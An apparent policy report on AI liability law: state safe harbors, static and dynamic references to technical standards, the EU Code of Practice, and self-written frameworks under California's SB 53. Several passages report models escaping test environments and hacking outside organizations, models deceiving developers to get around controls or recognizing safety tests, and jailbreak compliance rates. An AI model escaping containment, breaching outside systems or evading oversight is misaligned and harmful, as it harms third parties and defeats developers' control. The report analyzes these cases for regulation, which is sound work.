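Colorado's 2024 AI Act contained two safe harbors for companies accused of failing to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Under one, a company that carried out the Act's more specific duties, such as preparing documentation, got a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care. The attorney general would then have had to prove otherwise.

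The second was an affirmative defense for a company that found and fixed a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. The company also had to follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks, or a comparable framework, and prove that it met all these conditions. Requiring a company to look for problems and fix them is a sensible addition, because it could otherwise qualify through paperwork alone.

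Nobody ever used either protection, because Colorado replaced the Act before it took effect. The state had postponed it from February to June 30, 2026, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon writes in *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* that the new law drops both the duty of "reasonable care" and the affirmative defenses. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first was "pretty aggressive".

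The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) took effect on January 1, 2026. It forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage violence or self-harm, among other things. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation. A company can also avoid liability if it discovers the violation through feedback or testing, or through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's AI guidance or a similar framework.

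TRAIGA's protections fit its prohibitions badly. The law presumes that every company used reasonable care, without requiring the company to do anything to earn that presumption. But the bans depend on intent, so the attorney general would normally have to prove something worse than carelessness even without the presumption. It is probably left over from an earlier draft, which imposed a duty of reasonable care. The protection for companies that discover violations through testing is also an odd fit, because a company would normally know whether it intended to discriminate, though a large company might discover that one of its teams did. No court seems to have ruled on these provisions yet.

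### California's SB 813

The first version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone, certification would have been an affirmative defense to any claim except one for intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis gave the example of a company that buys a certified self-driving system, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue either the company or the developer, because neither intended the death. The analysis warned that companies would have an incentive not to examine certified products too closely, since what they learned might later help prove intent.

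Academics and other supporters replied that the bill would give companies clarity and a reason to meet demanding safety requirements. The trial lawyers' association, Consumer Attorneys of California, argued that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good safety practices, so a company that met good certification requirements could tell the jury. The association also argued that injured people should still be able to sue if the certifiers' requirements were poor.

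In response, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that an injured person could overcome it with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption". This requirement adds little, because anyone suing for negligence already needs evidence of carelessness to win. On paper, the amendment replaced near immunity with a rule close to existing law. The bill still stalled in committee in May 2025, according to BillTrack50 (2025).

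Lawmakers revived SB 813 without the presumption, and Governor Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations. Companies do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that follows an identified technical standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome.

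SB 813 therefore ended up close to what the trial lawyers had argued for. A developer can use a favorable audit as evidence of care, and an injured person can presumably use a critical one as evidence of carelessness. This gives developers some reason to get audited but no guarantee that the audit will protect them. A developer that expects bad results may prefer not to be audited.

### Illinois SB 3444

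The strongest recent proposal to protect frontier developers was Illinois SB 3444, which OpenAI backed. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, the bill's text, covers "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human control in a way that would be a crime for a person. A developer would not be liable for such harm if it:

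- had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model; and
- had published a report on the model's risk assessments at release.

The bill required the protocol to describe the developer's tests, risk thresholds and safeguards, but it set no minimum quality for them. Suppose a developer promised in its protocol to test for weapons risks for two days, and did so. If someone then used the model to kill 5,000 people, the victims' families would have to show that the developer was reckless. Proof that any careful company would have tested for a month might not be enough. The developer could also stop monitoring the model after release without losing its protection, because it only had to follow the protocol until release.

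Some developers could have qualified for the safe harbor without following their protocols. A developer that had written a similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements for AI models, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. The first option did not require proof that the developer had kept its agreement.

SB 3444 would also have given developers more protection from liability for larger disasters, and liability is already weakest for the largest ones. If a model helped someone make a chemical weapon that injured 99 people and did little property damage, the victims could sue the developer for ordinary negligence, but they could not if it injured 100.

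Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90 percent of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). A poll asking whether published safety plans should count in a company's favor might have gotten a different answer. The bill missed its deadlines and went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires large developers to have an independent audit every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

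### When a safe harbor becomes a ceiling

The California Senate analysis argued that SB 1047 would have set a floor for AI safety, while the original SB 813 would have set "a ceiling". The earlier hypothetical, in which a company chose between low, medium and high care, shows when this argument holds.

Suppose the company can also choose basic care, which costs $3 million and leaves $14 million in expected harm, for a total cost to society of $17 million. A safe harbor fully shields from liability any company that takes at least basic care. Without the safe harbor, a company whose victims can trace every harm would choose high care. Courts would rarely hold it liable at that level, so high care would cost it $9.6 million including expected damages, slightly less than the $9.8 million for medium care. The total cost to society would be $15 million. With the safe harbor, the company chooses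 basic care because it spends only $3 million and owes no damages. Society is $2 million worse off, and the victims get no compensation.

The same safe harbor helps if victims can trace only a tenth of the harm. Without it, the company would choose low care, which costs society $22 million ($2 million for the care and $20 million in harm). The company would pay only $3.8 million of that, because victims can trace $2 million of the harm and courts would hold it liable 90 percent of the time. With the safe harbor, basic care is cheaper for the company at $3 million, and the cost to society falls to $17 million. The best argument for safe harbors is that they can attract companies that would otherwise do almost nothing.

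Lawmakers could demand more by protecting only companies that take at least medium care, which costs $5 million. The company whose victims can trace every harm would then choose medium care, the best level for society. The other company would still choose low care, which costs it only $3.8 million. Protection from lawsuits is worth little to a company that rarely loses them, so a demanding safe harbor works best where liability is already a serious threat.

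Small businesses often resemble the company that does too little, so the Texas law's simple conditions are reasonable for them. Frontier developers, by contrast, already test their models, and California requires the large ones to publish safety frameworks and follow them. A safe harbor that required little more than this, as SB 3444 did, would reward them for things they already had to do. A more demanding one might improve their precautions against ordinary harms, but it would be a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because developers could never pay for most of the damage anyway.

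Even a well-chosen condition can become too lenient as technology improves. If a law protected every developer that ran a particular set of 2026 tests, developers would have little legal reason to replace those tests after models learned to recognize them. Ohio's one-year deadline reduces this problem, but only if someone keeps revising the frameworks. Full protection also stops courts from raising expectations themselves. If the law had protected tugboat owners who followed common practice, Judge Hand could not have held the owner in *The T.J. Hooper* liable for lacking working radios.

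Utah's exception for known threats is a useful partial remedy. Applied to AI, it would remove protection from a developer that learned of a dangerous flaw and left it in place, even if the model had passed every required test. But the exception could discourage developers from looking for flaws, so it would work best alongside a duty to keep testing. Lawmakers could also limit the protection to punitive damages. A developer would then still have to compensate people it carelessly injured, so it would save money by preventing injuries from flaws the required tests had missed.

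## How can a law refer to technical guidance that keeps changing?

A law can stay current by referring to a document that experts revise, so the legislature doesn't have to rewrite the details. In the United States, a binding duty usually can't change automatically when such a document is revised. Many laws therefore use looser references, which leave a regulator or judge to decide how much weight to give the document. The European Union has the most developed system of this kind for AI, but its guidance still lets developers choose how much risk is acceptable.

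### Static and dynamic references

A law incorporates a document by reference when it makes the document binding by naming it. Suppose a state requires developers to run every test in a published guide. The 2026 edition lists ten tests, and the 2027 edition adds five more. A static reference adopts only the 2026 edition, so the law still requires ten tests. A dynamic reference adopts each new edition when it comes out, so the law now requires fifteen, even though no legislator or official has looked at the extra five.

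Federal agencies must use static references in their regulations. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits a reference to the approved edition and excludes later revisions. An agency that wants to adopt a newer edition normally has to propose the change and consider public comments, and it may not do this for decades. Federal workplace safety regulations, for example, still refer to a 1970 technical standard for grinding wheels.

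Congress has more freedom to adopt rules that others may change. On military bases, federal law borrows the surrounding state's criminal law, including crimes the state adds later, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1958. But those changes come from an elected legislature, and courts are more suspicious of changes made by a private organization.

Many state constitutions forbid the legislature to give its lawmaking power to anyone else. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017). A 1996 law required doctors to rate injured workers under "the most recent edition" of an American Medical Association guide, and a rating below 50 percent could limit how long a worker received benefits. Protz was rated at 10 percent under the sixth edition, which did not exist in 1996. The court struck down the provision because the legislature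 had let a private association change the law as it liked. In 2018 the legislature passed a replacement that named the sixth edition.

A Pennsylvania law that tied a safety duty to "the latest version" of a private AI testing guide would probably fail for the same reason. Ohio's cybersecurity defense also follows new editions but is less vulnerable to this challenge, because a company that ignores a revision loses the defense but doesn't break the law.

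*Incorporation by Reference* (Bremer, 2013) discusses two ways agencies have made static references more flexible. An agency can put technical details in guidance, which is easier to revise because it isn't binding, or it can decide that following a newer edition is equivalent to following the old one. The second approach would suit AI testing fairly well. Developers could switch to a better test without waiting for a new regulation, though the agency could not force developers to switch.

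### "State of the art" and "best practice"

Lawmakers can also refer to the general level of technical knowledge instead of naming a document. German law does this with three phrases of increasing strictness: the "generally accepted rules of technology", the "state of the art", and the "state of science and technology". The Constitutional Court explained the differences in a 1978 decision about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar.

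Suppose researchers invent a way to keep a model from recognizing safety tests. Under the first phrase, developers would have to use it once most practitioners accepted it. Under the second, they would have to use it once leading companies had shown that it worked, even if most others had not adopted it. The third phrase, which applied to the reactor, is based on the latest scientific knowledge, so the government must refuse the license if science shows that a precaution is necessary but nobody can build it yet.

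The court upheld this phrase, the strictest, even though it was vague. It reasoned that fixed safety requirements in the statute could keep protection from improving as knowledge advanced.

American laws seldom draw these distinctions. A duty to follow "industry best practices" could mean doing what most companies do or what the most careful one does, and in AI these can differ greatly. The EU's Code of Practice is clearer, defining best practice as the methods that developers of the most advanced models accept as the best available, and the state of the art as going beyond them. California's SB 53 avoids the problem by requiring developers to describe how they use best practices but not to adopt any.

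### The tugboats without radios

When a law requires only reasonable care, other companies' practices are evidence of what is reasonable, but they are not conclusive. Judge Hand's 1932 decision in *The T.J. Hooper* is the best-known explanation of why.

In March 1928, the tugs Montrose and T.J. Hooper were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast to New York. Other tugs in the area heard a gale warning on the government's twice-daily radio forecasts and took shelter. The captains of the Montrose and the Hooper had their own radio sets, but neither worked. They kept going past a safe harbor in Delaware, and each tug lost a barge.

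The trial judge thought that radios were almost universal on coastal tugs. Judge Hand counted only the sets that owners supplied, and found that just one company supplied them. He still held the tugs' owner liable, writing that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He reasoned that courts must make the final decision about which precautions are required, because some are so important that leaving them out is inexcusable even if everyone does it.

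Courts are usually more lenient with doctors, since most states judge them by what other doctors do. The Washington Supreme Court made an exception in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because it was rare at that age, and a 32-year-old woman lost much of her sight. The court found her doctors negligent because the test was cheap, harmless and reliable.

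AI developers might argue that courts should treat them like doctors, because judges can't second-guess specialized work. Under *Helling*, that argument would fail for a simple precaution, such as keeping records of failed tests, but would be stronger for a new training method with uncertain side effects. In both cases, an injured person who can point to guidance published two years earlier that recommends a precaution doesn't have to prove that the developer could have thought of it.

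### What the EU's Code of Practice adds to Article 55

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful models four duties:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, with methods that reflect the state of the art
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- track and report serious incidents
- maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and the equipment it runs on

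The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how to carry these out. Its Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments. A developer must write a framework for managing risk, study four dangers (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), and send the Commission a report on each model. It must also decide beforehand how much risk it will accept. If a model exceeds that level, the developer must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market.

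The Code's requirement is more specific than "assess and mitigate", but each developer chooses how much risk to accept. Suppose one company accepts a model that gives a trained biologist some help with a pathogen, and another accepts only a model that gives none. Both can follow the Code if they justify their choices and keep to them. The Commission can challenge a weak justification, but the Code sets no numerical limit for it to enforce.

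A developer can show that it complies with Article 55 in three ways.

| Route | Legal effect | Available in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a harmonized technical standard | Presumption of conformity with the duties it covers | No, none exists for these models |
| Follow the Code | Developer may rely on it to show compliance, but it is not conclusive | Yes |
| Use other "adequate means" | Developer must persuade the Commission | Yes |

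Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed the Code. Microsoft signed too. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code went further than the Act.

Signing the Code mostly changes what the Commission looks at. If a company has signed, the Commission can concentrate on whether it keeps the Code's commitments. A company that has not signed must explain its own methods and can expect more questions. The Commission can also take the commitments into account when it sets a fine. But Article 55 still applies to companies that refuse to sign, so Meta still has to assess and mitigate its models' risks.

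### What the AI Office has done since August

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these duties, got its powers on August 2, 2026. According to the Commission, the office can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards, have a model withdrawn, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, far above SB 53's cap.

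The office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which are discussions with a developer about its practices. Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24. More than 30 companies received them, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Many of the questions concerned copyright. The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the office asked how these companies prevented people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model after release.

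A more difficult case followed. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the office asked about every containment breach by a model, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result.

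The companies may not have to answer for the incidents under the Act. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. The Act doesn't apply to testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. An accidental escape fits neither category well, because the developer meant to run a closed test but the model acted on real computers. If the exemption applies, even the best technical guidance on containment would not help the AI Office punish such a breach.

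No fine under Article 55 had become public by early December. The office also has limited capacity. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. A panel of 60 scientists now helps and contributed questions for the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. So far the office has been gathering evidence, so nobody can yet learn from its decisions what "mitigate" requires.

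### Late technical standards delayed part of the AI Act

The Code is supposed to be temporary. The EU usually fills in a vague duty with a harmonized technical standard, which the Commission requests from private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's official journal. Regulators must then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal duties it covers. They can still prove otherwise, and a company can comply in another way if it can defend its choice.

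This system has worked for toys, lifts and many other products since the 1980s. A toy maker doesn't have to argue about whether a doll is "safe" if the doll passes the listed tests. The reference is static, because a new edition of a standard counts only after the Commission lists it.

The EU planned to use the same system for high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards on risk management, accuracy, cybersecurity and other topics by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. From August 2026, companies would have had to meet duties such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy without the standards meant to explain them.

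In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, citing the missing technical standards as a main reason. The proposal, part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, would have tied the start of the duties to the arrival of the standards, with a final deadline in case they never came. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives them as December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems, a delay of 16 months, and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products, a delay of 12 months.

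Article 55 stayed on schedule, partly because the Code was ready. Independent experts wrote it in less than a year and finished about three weeks before the duties began. Lawmakers who rely on outside guidance should therefore decide what happens if it is late. A general duty can still apply in the meantime, and guidance can add details as it arrives, but companies will press for a delay if the law has led them to expect instructions.

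### Why NIST's framework makes a poor legal test

The United States has no equivalent of the Code. The document lawmakers mention most often is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: *govern* (assign responsibility for risks), *map* (work out how a system might cause harm), *measure* (test it) and *manage* (decide what to do about the results). It lists 72 more specific outcomes under these functions.

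Two of the outcomes in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework are that an organization has decided on its risk tolerance and written it down, and that a system's remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". NIST deliberately let each organization decide how much risk to tolerate, because the framework covers everything from spam filters to medical devices.

Suppose one developer accepts a filter that lets through one dangerous request in 100, and another accepts one in 100,000. If both write down their limit, test the filter and stay within the limit, both have achieved the framework's outcomes, despite very different levels of safety. A court can use the framework to identify a company that did no testing or set no limit, but it needs another source to decide whether the limit was reasonable.

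A certificate would not solve this. Outside auditors can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, an international technical standard on managing AI, but they check whether the company has an adequate management system, and a company with one can still decide to release a dangerous model.

A state that refers to whatever version of the NIST framework is current also lets federal officials change its law. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from it. If a state legislature had relied on the framework to prevent discrimination, a later edition might no longer cover the subject. This is a practical concern because Texas and Colorado, in its first AI law, both tied defenses to the framework.

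The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a group within NIST that tests advanced models, could supply some of the missing numbers. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in June 2025. CAISI cannot punish anyone, and developers give it access to their models under voluntary agreements.

In September 2025, CAISI reported that the most secure model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards. The American models used for comparison complied with 8 percent. A developer whose model failed as often as DeepSeek's would have trouble calling its safeguards reasonable, because competitors had clearly done better, even though these results don't set a pass mark.

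Such comparisons help courts and companies only if they are public. But National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models, citing national security, according to Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*. The government may learn more from CAISI's work than before, but injured people and state attorneys general can't cite unpublished reports.

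### Who writes the guidance?

A common objection to all these references is that they let companies write their own law. Technical committees need experts, and most of the experts work for the companies being regulated. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, found that more than half of the members of the European committee on AI technical standards came from companies or consultancies. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, the White House shared a draft of its framework for reviewing new models with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits. Small companies and the public had no similar chance to suggest changes.

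Companies can use their influence over a standards body to hurt a competitor, as the Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) shows. The society published a safety code for boilers that 46 states had adopted at least in part. Hydrolevel made a new device that shut off a boiler when its water ran low. An executive at its main competitor was vice chairman of the committee that interpreted this part of the code. He helped arrange a letter from the society suggesting that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe, and the competitor's salespeople showed the letter to customers. The Court held the society liable under antitrust law.

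Companies can reasonably reply that they know the most about their models, and that guidance written without them might require tests that don't work. Borak (2026) reported in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic think industry practices can keep up with the technology and prevent a race to the bottom, if those practices develop alongside government oversight.

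How convincing this is depends on who makes the final decision. In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a federal phone subsidy program that relies on a private company's estimates of how much money is needed, because the Federal Communications Commission can reject them. A static reference similarly lets officials reject any new edition of a technical standard. The Code of Practice limits companies' role further, since academics and other independent experts wrote it and companies could only comment. When a law refers to industry custom, courts can reject the custom as inadequate, as one did in the T.J. Hooper case.

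A veto doesn't help much if officials don't understand what they are approving. It also works better against a bad requirement than against a missing one. If a committee of developers leaves out an expensive precaution, a regulator without its own experts may never notice.

### Law that people cannot read

Another objection is that people should be able to read the law without paying for it. Standards bodies often own the copyright in their standards and sell copies, so a company might have to buy them to find out what a statute requires.

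In 2018 two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for access to four harmonized technical standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, mainly to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The EU's Court of Justice ruled for the nonprofits in March 2024 (case C-588/21 P). It held that harmonized standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people must be able to check what the law requires of them. The court found that this public interest outweighed the standards bodies' commercial interests. The same reasoning should cover technical standards for AI once the Commission lists them.

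American agencies must make documents they incorporate "reasonably available", which doesn't have to mean free. In *Incorporation by Reference* (2014), the Office of the Federal Register responded to a petition to define the phrase. It declined to require free online copies, but told agencies to summarize each document and explain how people could get it. Anyone can inspect a copy in Washington. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed Public.Resource.Org to post incorporated technical standards online for free for noncommercial use.

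Standards bodies reply that selling standards funds their work, and that without sales, taxpayers or member companies would have to pay. Public money seems better for AI safety standards, because relying more on companies would increase their influence over the content. The cost would be small compared with the sums that depend on the standards.

The federal framework for reviewing AI models raises a more serious problem because the public can't read it, even for a fee. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary process through which developers share advanced models with the government before release. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the government can have access for up to 30 days and that the threshold for covering a model is classified. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model qualifies,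 according to Fortune (2026). Officials finished the framework around August 1 and showed it to companies that had agreed to take part, but not to the public.

More than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI pre-release review framework (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework itself. Its reasons include national security and confidential business information (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026). No court seems to have ruled on the refusal.

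The administration's voluntary framework is not law, and the president's order states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing, but a developer that watched what followed would be unlikely to treat the government's next request as optional. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the public market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it widely only after the government agreed.

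Secrecy would also make the framework hard to use in court. Federal law generally prevents an agency from using unpublished requirements against someone who had no actual notice of them, so the government would have trouble enforcing the framework against a developer that never received a copy. After an accident, a company that did receive one might cite its successful review as evidence of reasonable care, and the victims could not tell whether the review had tested for the danger that hurt them or had looked only at hacking.

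The government has good reason to hide some details, because a developer could train its model to pass a known test and an attacker could learn which weaknesses officials had found. According to Axios, Trump's order requires secrecy only for the tests and the threshold, so the White House could publish which risks it reviews, who decides, how long a review can take and how a company can appeal.

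## What happens when developers write the safety commitments themselves?

A law can take its detailed requirements from the company it regulates instead of from outside experts. California's SB 53 requires each large AI developer to publish its own safety framework and lets the state fine any developer that fails to follow it. The state can check whether a developer kept a specific promise much more easily than whether it was careful. But developers choose the wording and can change it later, so those that promise the most face the strictest obligations.

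### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the law, lists ten topics that a framework must cover:

- using technical standards and industry best practices
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has reached them
- reducing the risks that these tests reveal
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
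- using outside assessors
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure the company follows its own procedures
- managing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models

A developer has to describe its approach to each topic, but the law sets no minimum for how good the approach must be. A framework that didn't address model weights would violate the law, but one stating that the company rarely uses outside assessors probably would not. The legislature wrote in its findings that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but it didn't make due care a legal duty.

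With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models. Anyone can compare the published summaries with the framework, though the developer may remove trade secrets and security details.

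SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. This resembles the FTC's deception theory, but the state doesn't have to show that the statement mattered to consumers. The ban excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but there is no such excuse for breaking the framework itself. If a developer reports that it finished a promised test because its staff reasonably but wrongly believed they had, the statement is lawful, but the developer has still broken its promise.

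Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in under an hour. Unlike the House's FRONTIER Act, SB 53 doesn't count each day of a violation separately, so a court would have to decide whether a month without a promised safeguard is one violation or many. The penalty section names only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law but apparently owe no fine under it.

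The section doesn't mention injunctions either. The attorney general might be able to get one under California's general unfair competition law, which covers business practices that violate other laws. The wording of the framework would then matter again. A judge could easily order a company to run a test it had promised to run, but an order to take "appropriate" precautions would be too vague to enforce, as the FTC's order against LabMD was.

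Proving a violation requires evidence from inside the company. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed them to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The law relies more on whistleblowers. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their precautions while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims, though so far the law relies more on trust than on verification.

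### The July breakout and the 2026 changes

SB 53's incident rules did not cover the best-known AI safety incident of 2026. OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face in July, but the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require an injury, a death or a realized catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

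In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models in training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behavior that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, called OpenAI the first major lab to request changes to the law. No amendment seems to have passed by early December.

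A company that knows its own systems can make a specific promise about a failure that lawmakers did not think of. Such a promise might have covered the breakout without any change to the law. If OpenAI's framework had guaranteed that models under test could not reach the internet, the breakout would have violated that guarantee.

In September, California Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may carry out audits needed to comply with state law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing. SB 53 doesn't require an audit, so the registry will do little for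 frontier safety unless the legislature adds that requirement.

### How New York and Illinois differ

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
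| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

As amended, New York's RAISE Act also combines a published framework with a ban on false statements. It creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The department enforces the Part 500 cybersecurity regulation and has years of experience checking whether companies' security certifications are true, which California's Office of Emergency Services lacks.

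Illinois is the only one of the three states to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must publish the audit reports with sensitive details removed (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). The framework and audit duties start a year after the rest of the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so nobody will know for some time how well the audits work.

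The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting a safety process to showing that it operates as intended. That is a considerable improvement, but it depends on how specifically the framework describes the process. If a framework promises three weeks of biological testing for every model, an auditor can find from the test logs that one model got only two. With a promise of "appropriate" testing, the auditor can confirm little more than that tests took place. The FRONTIER Act's IVOs, by contrast, would judge whether the precautions were good enough.

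Other states may copy the basic design. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among its examples.

### Precise and loose promises

The wording of these commitments can vary a lot, as OpenAI's two published frameworks show. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a fairly precise promise about models that speed up AI research. One trigger is a model that produces a generational improvement, such as the step from the o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks). The pace must be sustainable for several months. If a model reaches this level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified strong enough safeguards.

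An enforcer could compare the dates of successive models to check whether development had stopped. The enforcer and the company could still disagree, since the company decides what counts as a generation and which safeguards are strong enough, but they would be arguing about a few identifiable facts.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is much looser about safeguards in general. The company promises to tailor them "as appropriate, to mitigate systemic risks to acceptable levels". It decides whether a model has crossed a risk threshold partly through a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. To prove a breach, the attorney general would need experts to testify about what was appropriate, as in a dispute over "reasonable care". OpenAI also promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and when that reasoning might stop holding. This promise is easier to enforce because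 the state would have a simple case if OpenAI released a model without such a document.

OpenAI identifies the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53. It describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which sometimes goes beyond the law. OpenAI could therefore argue that breaking that document's promise to halt would not violate SB 53. The attorney general could reply that OpenAI itself says the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". The state could also argue that the abandoned promise had misled the public about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

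A developer's commitment can be precise enough to enforce and still be weak. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that allowed it to release a model that answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as those for help with biological weapons. An enforcer could check that number in a day. But if each attempt had a 5 percent chance of success, someone making 20 independent attempts would have about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

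### Changing the promise

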